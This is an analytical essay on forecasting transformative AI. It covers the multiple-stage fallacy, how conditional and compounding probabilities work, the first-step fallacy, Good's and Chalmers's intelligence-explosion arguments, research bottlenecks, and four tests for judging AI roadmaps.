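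According to OpenAI's figures for its own research staff in August 2026, its agents did about 25 hours of work for every day that a person worked, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day. That comes to about $24 an hour, or somewhat more. This estimate is rough because it mixes an average with a median, and an hour of an agent's work may be worth less than an hour of a person's. The agents can't do most jobs, so nobody has completed this step. But AI that does skilled work in at least one field already costs about as little as the paper required. This suggests that the brain was as poor a basis for estimating running costs as it was for Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates.

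The factor for learning speed has held up better. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, one of the two authors explained that a program can teach itself Go so quickly because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and work out who won. Driving offers neither advantage, so companies have to send out real cars and pay people to supervise them. This distinction fits what has happened since. Progress has been very fast in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, and slower in driving.

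There is less evidence on the other factors. The same author argued that robot bodies are a separate obstacle from intelligence. Plenty of people would operate robots remotely for a dollar an hour, yet companies rarely hire them, which suggests that existing robots could not do most jobs even with a human mind in control. The last five factors will remain unresolved for years, because the deadline is 17 years away.

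Even if the first three steps were certain, the other seven would multiply to only about 10%. But some of those seven should also rise if the early steps are completed soon. The author said in the discussion that the chance of a derailment was high partly because transformative AGI, if it came at all, would probably come near the end of the period, leaving little time to recover from a war or a depression. If the first three steps were complete by 2030, 13 years would remain. With those steps certain, raising every later factor that is below 90% to 90% would give a total of about 50%.

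The 0.4% is also not an estimate for superintelligence. A system far more capable than any person would fail the paper's test if it were too expensive to run or could not do physical work. Leaving out the steps for running costs, robots and mass production and multiplying the other seven figures gives about 9%. This adjustment is crude because the later probabilities are conditional on the earlier steps. In a separate comment, Sanders agreed that the odds of AGI by 2043 are "much, much higher" than those of transformative AGI.

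### Nate Silver's six stages

In a Facebook post from early 2016, Yudkowsky had already described a general problem with such estimates, which he called the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies the probabilities and gets a small number. Yudkowsky objected that this method can make almost anything look improbable, including things that later happen.

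His main example was a forecast by Nate Silver, a statistician known for predicting elections. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to survive: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame at the convention. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each stage, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%.

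By March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74%. Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably judged the later stages by how weak Trump looked in August, and should instead have imagined a world in which Trump had already won several contests.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there was a 50% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing every stage, and a 50% chance that he was a weak one, with a 10% chance at every stage. Seen from August, he has a 50% chance at each stage, just as Silver said. But his chance of passing all six is

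0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%.

Once he has passed four stages, he is almost certainly a strong candidate, so his chance of passing the last two is about 81%. Because his strength as a candidate affects every stage, his chance of passing all six is 17 times what it would be if the stages were independent, even though the six separate probabilities are unchanged.

Silver's list also included a sixth stage, a fight at the convention, that Trump skipped because he won enough delegates in the primaries. Removing that stage doubles Silver's estimate to about 3%.

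The comparison with the markets is not quite fair to Silver. By March, traders knew that Trump had passed four stages, by how much he had won, and how badly his rivals were doing. His chances would have been lower if he had scraped through those stages. Yudkowsky conceded that a low starting estimate might not have been crazy. Morris (2016) reported in Fortune that Silver had raised his estimate to 12–13% by January. After Trump won, Silver wrote that the early odds had not come from a statistical model, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. He also thought he should have started at 10–12%, a view Sam Wang (2016) discusses in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*. The nomination would have been a surprise even at those odds, so most of Silver's error was in treating it as almost impossible rather than unlikely.

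*The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) connects Yudkowsky's argument to psychologists' claim that people mistakenly fail to multiply the probabilities in a chain of independent events. This habit may be more reasonable than it looks, because stages in real life are seldom independent, and someone who has completed five has usually shown that the sixth is achievable.

### Is it a fallacy?

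Yudkowsky gave two other reasons why such estimates come out too low. Forecasters forget that there may be more than one way to reach a stage. They also dislike extreme probabilities, and small adjustments towards the middle compound over many steps. If ten steps each have a 99% chance of success, the goal has about a 90% chance. A cautious forecaster who gives each step 95% gets about 60%, and one who gives each step 90% gets about 35%. A sceptic can also lower the estimate by listing more steps.

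The same trick can also make a goal look likely. An enthusiast can list ten separate routes to it and give each a modest 20% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. People who write roadmaps also have reasons to overstate the probability of each step. If ten steps that each look 90% likely are really 70% likely, the chance that all ten succeed is 3%, not 35%.

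Yudkowsky went too far in recommending that people avoid the method altogether. The product rule is a theorem, so any error must be in the numbers or the list of steps. His most scathing example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) and in a note added to Yudkowsky's post. He said his probabilities were already conditional and he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He also wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. One participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

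But conditioning properly is hard even for someone who knows the rule. A commenter on the post pointed out that Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that happened, the most likely explanation would be something other than luck, perhaps that cryonics had become a large and successful industry. Such an industry would also be more likely to develop a way to revive people. The commenter doubted that anyone could adjust each of Kaufman's roughly 30 probabilities for everything the earlier successes implied.

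Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defended their paper on grounds similar to Kaufman's. One of them wrote in the forum discussion that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, and that "precisely our uncertainty about the future" had led to the product of 0.4%. This is less reassuring than he intended. Someone who is very uncertain about ten things, and so gives each a middling probability, can end up 99.6% sure that they won't all happen, which is the pattern Yudkowsky warned about.

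A critic in the discussion made a deeper objection, that many of the ten steps are not really requirements. If algorithms turn out much better than expected, chips can be worse. Very capable AI could do useful work with existing robots, while weaker AI would need much better ones. He gave the example of five independent, normally distributed numbers. Their sum has a 50% chance of being above its average, but the estimate's method is like requiring all five numbers to be above their own averages, which has a chance of 1 in 32, or about 3%. Conditional probabilities do not fix this, because they still give the chance that every step happens, even if the outcome doesn't need every step.

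The objection is strong for the technical factors but weaker for the derailments. The critic asked whether a war over Taiwan was supposed to make AGI impossible. The author answered that most wars would not delay AGI beyond 2043, and that 70% was the chance of avoiding one that would. Defined that way, the factor belongs in the product. But the critic had a point that the list should also include events that might speed AI up.

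### What each correction is worth

The table starts from the earlier plan of ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success. It shows how the overall probability changes when one assumption changes, and then when all of them do.

| Assumptions | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|
| Ten independent steps at 90% | 35% |
| A shared cause: half the time every step has a 98% chance, and half the time 82% | 48% |
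| A second, independent route with a 30% chance | 54% |
| An unlisted eleventh step with a 50% chance | 17% |
| All three changes, with the unlisted step needed only on the first route | 47% |
| All three changes, with the unlisted step needed on both routes | 32% |

The second line keeps the average chance of each step at 90%. The third comes from 1 − (1 − 0.35) × (1 − 0.30), the chance that at least one of the two routes succeeds.

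Each kind of change has happened in practice. Chip makers nearly reached the transistor density in the 2001 roadmap without adopting the larger wafers it listed, because they had other ways to increase density. Lenat's team entered far more rules than planned and still lacked a way for Cyc to learn by itself. An unlisted step is the hardest to allow for, because a forecaster has to give a probability to something nobody has thought of. Including a line for "anything else" is better than omitting it, but its probability is a guess. In his cryonics estimate, Kaufman at first gave a good deal of probability to such unnamed problems, then removed most of it after long discussions turned up no new ones.

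The last two lines of the table differ by 15 percentage points only because of where the missing step falls. In AI, different training methods might be alternative routes, so an obstacle to one need not matter much. A shortage of chips or electricity, however, would slow nearly all of them.

### Why median dates do not add up

Estimating when a chain of steps will be complete requires a different calculation from estimating the probability that it will be. If a goal needs three steps, one after another, and each has a median duration of one year, the median total is not necessarily three years.

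Suppose too that the durations are independent and follow an exponential distribution. This means that the chance of finishing in the next month is always the same, however long the work has already taken. It is a reasonable model of waiting for a new idea and a poor one of routine construction. Half of such waits end within a year, but a quarter last more than two years and an eighth more than three. The long waits raise the mean to 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 years. Means add up, so the mean total is 4.3 years. The chance of finishing all three steps within t years is

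P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−λt) × (1 + λt + (λt)²/2), with λ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The median time to finish is about 3.9 years, and the chance of finishing within three years is only 34%. With ten such steps, the median is about 14 years instead of ten. This delay appears even when the median for every step is correct, so it is not caused by the planning fallacy.

However, 34% is much higher than the 12.5% chance that each of the three steps takes less than a year, because a quick step can make up for a slow one. Anyone who multiplies the chances that each milestone arrives on its scheduled date will therefore underestimate the chance that the last one arrives on time.

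The result also depends heavily on the deadline. The chance that all three steps are complete is 3% after one year, 34% after three and 78% after six. An event can therefore be very unlikely by one date and likely by a later one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the probability of transformative AGI at 0.4% by 2043 but 41% by 2100, and Sanders guessed about 3% by 2053. Readers who remember only "less than 1%" could easily think the paper claims that such AI is nearly impossible.

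If the durations have a shared cause, such as a lack of money, they tend to be long or short together. In the extreme case where all three are always equal, the median total falls to three years, but the chance of waiting more than ten years rises from 3% to 10%. If the durations are independent and teams can work on all three steps at the same time, they only have to wait for the slowest, and the median is 2.3 years. Some steps may also never be completed. If each of ten independent steps has a 10% chance of never being completed, the plan has a 65% chance of never succeeding, so it has no median completion date.

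### When each step speeds up the next

The calculation so far assumes that finishing one step does nothing to hurry the others. Forecasters who expect superintelligence soon think the opposite, because AI that can do research should bring the next AI sooner. But later steps may also need more work than earlier ones. Suppose that research runs twice as fast after each completed step:

| Work needed for each new step | Median duration of the three steps, in years | Median total |
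|---|---|---|
| Same as the one before | 1, 0.5 and 0.25 | 2.2 years |
| Twice as much | 1, 1 and 1 | 3.9 years |
| Four times as much | 1, 2 and 4 | 8.6 years |

With the same doubling in speed, progress can accelerate, stay steady or slow down. In the first row, even an endless series of steps would take only 2.9 years on average, which is how Solomonoff could derive infinite progress at a finite date. In the other two rows, the series would never finish.

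If each step speeds up research enough, almost all of the total time is spent waiting for the first step. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that research would run 5 times as fast after their first milestone and 25 times as fast after their second. With those speed-ups, and the same amount of work in every step, the median total would be 1.4 years. A one-year error in dating the first step would then matter more than anything that came after it.

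In the forum discussion, the author said his biggest disagreement with the critic was probably about the rate at which AI improves itself. He wrote that if the rate is high, the paper's probabilities will look too low and too independent of one another. METR's finding that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research in 2026 supports the critic on this point. But it covers only the speed of research, and nobody has yet measured how much more work each later step will need.

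## Whether early steps are evidence for the last one

To estimate the probability of completing a whole roadmap, a forecaster needs a probability for its last step, but nobody has yet seen a machine go from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. People who publish roadmaps often cite completed steps as a reason to expect the rest. Critics have objected to this reasoning since about 1960.

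### The first-step fallacy

The objection began with machine translation. In June 1952 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the only person who spent more than half his working time on it. By the end of 1958 it occupied the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time researchers. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), Bar-Hillel wrote that quick early progress had made many researchers feel that a working system would soon exist. But they had solved the easy problems first, and the few that remained were "very hard indeed", so counting the solved problems made the job look nearly finished when it wasn't.

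Bar-Hillel also thought he could almost prove that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable, because translators rely on what they know about the world. *The Future of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962) gives the example of "slow neutrons and protons". A physicist usually knows whether the protons are slow too, but a program can't determine this from a dictionary and a grammar alone.

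Feigenbaum and a colleague, Julian Feldman, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus (1965) objected in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim tangible progress towards flight to the Moon, an image that made the objection famous. Feigenbaum and Feldman had also argued that nobody had found any evidence of an insurmountable hurdle on the way to human intelligence. Dreyfus replied that alchemists could have said the same about turning lead into gold. He was right that a lack of proof that a goal is impossible is poor evidence that it can be reached, but this doesn't show that the hurdle exists.

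Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, credits Bar-Hillel with the name "first-step fallacy". In her version, people wrongly place narrow and general intelligence on one continuum, so they see any impressive program as progress towards general AI. Her examples are Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson, and GPT-3, each of which people had called a step towards general AI.

Neither Deep Blue's methods nor Watson's led much further towards general AI, but GPT-3's led to far more general systems. OpenAI built GPT-3's successors by extending the same method, and five years later one of them passed the Turing test. This doesn't make GPT-3 a step towards superintelligence.

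Sceptics also underestimated machine translation. In 2021 Mitchell listed translation between hundreds of languages among the things that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines. Bar-Hillel was right that dictionaries and grammar rules would not be enough, but he had dismissed translating with machines that learn as premature at best, and researchers eventually succeeded with such machines. The first-step fallacy is a good reason to doubt that early success will continue, but Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus concluded that it would not, which needed a separate argument.

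### Goddard's rocket

One reply to the fallacy is that rocketry reached the Moon from a very small first step. On 16 March 1926 the American physicist Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket from a farm in Massachusetts. It flew for two and a half seconds and rose 12.5 metres, which is lower than many trees and about one part in 30 million of the distance to the Moon. The rocket that launched Apollo 11 to the Moon 43 years later also burned liquid fuel with liquid oxygen.

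So height gained can't be what separates the rocket from the tree. A traveller to the Moon mainly needs speed, about 11 km/s. Goddard's rocket averaged roughly 25 metres a second, about 1/400 of that, while someone sitting in a treetop has no speed. Engineers could also use the rocket equation to calculate the fuel and exhaust speed a large rocket would need. Nothing in the equation implied that rockets would stop working at greater heights, whereas trees stop growing at a little over 100 metres. Goddard had already shown in a vacuum chamber that rockets work without air to push against.

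People who didn't know the physics could not tell the two cases apart. In 1920 the New York Times claimed that a rocket couldn't work in a vacuum because it would have nothing to push against, and mocked Goddard for supposedly not knowing this. It printed a correction in July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon.

Probability theory gives a more general way to judge a completed step:

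odds after the step = odds before × P(step | the route works) / P(step | the route is a dead end).

People can climb trees whether or not trees lead to the Moon, so climbing one is no evidence that they do. Suppose a forecaster gives a route a 20% chance of reaching its goal, and the first step is certain to succeed if the route works. If the step would also have an 80% chance of succeeding on a dead-end route, its success raises the forecaster's estimate only to 24%. If that chance were 10%, the estimate would rise to 71%. Goddard's flight was weaker evidence that rockets could reach the Moon than the rocket equation was. The flight showed that a rocket could burn liquid fuel steadily enough to fly, but it didn't test guidance or large engines.

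Work that doesn't lead directly to a goal can still help people reach it. *The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes Dreyfus's point with Mount Everest instead of the tree, then warns of the opposite mistake. People can waste years attacking a problem directly when work on related problems would have shown them what the solution needs. For example, companies developed graphics chips for video games, and AI researchers later found them well suited to training neural networks.

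AI has nothing quite like the rocket equation. The closest candidate is a regularity in how language models improve: their errors in predicting text fall fairly smoothly as developers train them with more computing. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th piece of a text with N pieces, its loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ,

and its perplexity is e^L. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between eight equally likely continuations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using perplexity to compare models from different companies.

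In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi points out that OpenAI's perplexity figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's models became much more capable in that time, mostly through later stages of training that perplexity doesn't measure. Zvi also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. Goddard could calculate the speed he needed, but nobody knows what perplexity a superintelligent model would have, or whether any perplexity, however low, would be enough by itself.

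### Good's argument

Some writers have tried to establish the last step by reasoning instead of extrapolation. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion has this structure:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
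4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on, leaving human intelligence far behind.

The first line is a definition, so the argument doesn't show that anyone will build such a machine. A machine that far surpasses everyone at everything is already superintelligent by the usual definition, so Good's argument is about what would happen after a roadmap to superintelligence had succeeded. It can't help anyone get there from human-level AI.

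Armstrong and colleagues recommend looking for the unstated assumptions in an argument, because they are often the real source of disagreement. Good needs at least two such assumptions to get from the third line to the fourth. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer could presumably improve on it, but the improvement might be small and take decades. An explosion follows only if the improvements don't shrink too quickly and the work is limited by intelligence rather than something else, such as a shortage of chips.

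### Chalmers's argument

In a 2010 paper on the "singularity", the philosopher David Chalmers started from a less capable machine and stated more of the assumptions explicitly. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

| Premise | Main support | How it could fail |
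|---|---|---|
| There will be AI before long | Evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people should be able to do it too | People may lack the ideas, or need far longer than expected |
| If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after | People will have built AI by an extendible method | The method may stop working near human level |
| If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after | Each system can design a more intelligent one | The gains may shrink, or something other than intelligence may limit them |

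Chalmers added "absent defeaters" to every premise, to allow for disasters or a decision not to build such machines. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect superintelligence in 2028 rather than 2128.

The most useful part is the condition that the method be extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at reproduction doesn't produce geniuses. Chalmers thought that copying a brain might have the same limitation, since a more accurate copy is only more like the original. Climbing trees also fails the condition, while rocketry meets it.

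Today's training methods seem to meet the condition in some fields. In mathematics, where developers can train systems on automatically checked answers, AI has already outperformed human experts on some problems. It is much less clear whether more training would make a system better than the best people when it learns mainly from human writing and human grades.

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on how the gains change from one generation of machines to the next. Chalmers assumed that a more intelligent system would be proportionately better at designing its successor. The table, which starts from a level of 1 and a first gain of 10%, shows why this matters.

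| Gain in each generation | Level after 10 generations | After 25 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 2.6 | 10.8 | No limit |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … (10% divided by the generation number) | 1.33 | 1.45 | No limit, but reaching 2 takes about 620 generations |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … (halving) | 1.21 | 1.21 | Never above 1.22 |

In all three cases, every machine designs a better one. Observers who had seen only the first generation or two could hardly tell the cases apart, even though only the top row leads to anything like an explosion. The percentages also assume a scale that doesn't exist, on which one person can be 10% more intelligent than another.

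### Bottlenecks

Research also needs things that intelligence can't fully replace. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) says AI research could slow because tasks that are hard to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time, and because computing power could become more of a constraint as other obstacles disappear.

Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law for this kind of limit. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes

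1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. If AI does 90% of the work 100 times faster, the whole job goes only about nine times faster, and no increase in s can raise that above ten. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed a speed-up of 250 for their superintelligent AI researcher. To achieve that, AI would have to speed up at least 99.6% of the work, including the time researchers spend waiting for experiments. The formula is too pessimistic if researchers can change how they work, for instance by running fewer and better-chosen experiments, but it shows how much a small remaining task can matter.

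Some bottlenecks are irrelevant to whether superintelligence will exist. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. They discuss medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. A machine that had to wait for trial results could still be superintelligent. Shortages of chips and electricity are more serious for Chalmers's argument, because developers need both to build the next system.

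### What the steps measure

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also question whether the steps achieved so far lead towards automated research. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and its performance on open-ended ones. Most measurements of AI's research ability use verifiable tasks, so the results could keep improving while AI remained unable to do open-ended research.

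Their main evidence is an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The experiment used the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had to answer each question and write a paper. For each question, it got six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

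The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had proposed ideas close to the researchers' own, then discarded them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When automated reviewers criticised its drafts, it added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. It used less than half of its $3,000 budget and finished hours early, so it didn't fail for lack of time or money. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, went much the same way.

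Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own approach, but they understood the questions far better than ordinary reviewers would. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same submissions, the results implied that a fresh committee would reject about half of the accepted papers. The two-paper experiment is good evidence of a gap in mid-2026, but one measurement can't show that the gap is growing. Anthropic had also released stronger models by the time Kapoor and his co-authors wrote in November.

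Difficulty in checking the work doesn't explain every failure. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, needing human help only once, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. That success fits the explanation, because the task was long and messy but had an obvious end point. OpenAI's internal figures fit it less well. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, although a computer can test much of that code. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports a 69% success rate for communication tasks, which are harder to check objectively, though perhaps the standard for a successful message is lower.

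The best evidence against a deep divide is that AI already seems to be speeding up AI research, as METR found at Anthropic. In a survey of OpenAI's researchers, the median respondent would have given up 30% of their team's computing to keep the best coding agents for three months, or 40% of its staff in a separate question. But these answers measure how useful the agents are, not whether they can work alone. Naam also cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

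The two findings are compatible, because agents can save researchers a great deal of time on engineering while people still choose the questions and notice when an approach has failed. By Amdahl's formula, human judgement then limits the total speed-up until AI can supply it. This gap in judgement may close, since language models now routinely use background knowledge, which Bar-Hillel thought computers could never do. But closing that earlier gap took decades, and researchers had to find a different method rather than gradually improve translation by dictionary.

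### Four tests for a roadmap

These cases suggest four things to check before treating a roadmap's completed steps as evidence that people will reach its goal.

The roadmap should have a defined end point, as Apollo did. It helps to choose a narrower goal than superintelligence, such as a superhuman AI researcher, though outsiders may have to trust a company's claim that it has built one.

The measure of progress on each step should also measure progress toward the goal. Height is the wrong measure for a trip to the Moon, and inferences per second was the wrong one for the Fifth Generation project. A benchmark's name can hide a poor measure. Mitchell points out that systems had beaten people on benchmarks named after reading comprehension and language understanding, often by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions. A simple check is to imagine that a team has completed every step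 and ask whether it could still lack what it wanted.

There should be a reason to think that the list of steps is complete. Rocket engineers had equations that gave them one. Without a theory, the best substitute is probably a small version of the whole thing. Goddard's rocket was tiny, but it had tanks and an engine, and it flew. The equivalent in AI research would be an agent that carries out a modest project without help, from choosing the question to reaching a sound result, which is roughly what Kirgis and colleagues tested. One such success would be better evidence that the list is complete than a much higher score on engineering tasks alone.

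Finally, the early steps should have been able to fail. A step that would succeed even on a dead-end route adds little evidence, by the odds formula above. It also helps if the steps have dates. Events can confirm a roadmap without dates but not refute it, since its supporters can always say that the next step needs more time. A commenter on *AI prediction case study 2* raised the opposite objection to predictions that something will "never" happen, which events can refute but not confirm.

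Here is how four of the plans described earlier do on these tests:

| Plan | Defined end point | Steps measure the goal | Reason to think the list complete | Early steps could have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Yes | Yes, each flight tested part of the journey | Equations and test flights | Yes |
| Cyc | No | No, Lenat counted rules | None | Hardly, since staff could always add more rules |
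| *AI 2027* | Yes, but hard to grade | Partly for coding, unknown for the later steps | Mostly the forecasters' judgement | Yes, the growth of time horizons could have stalled |
| OpenAI's two targets | Only loosely | Partly, since the intern does little high-level planning | Unclear | Yes, but OpenAI graded the result itself |

*AI 2027* does better than Cyc mainly because its first part contained predictions that the following year's events could have contradicted. But continued growth in time horizons is evidence about coding. It provides little evidence about the 95 years of human research that Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated it would take to get from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in every field. A plan can also fail these tests and people can still reach its goal later by another route, as they did with the conversing computers that JIPDEC wanted.
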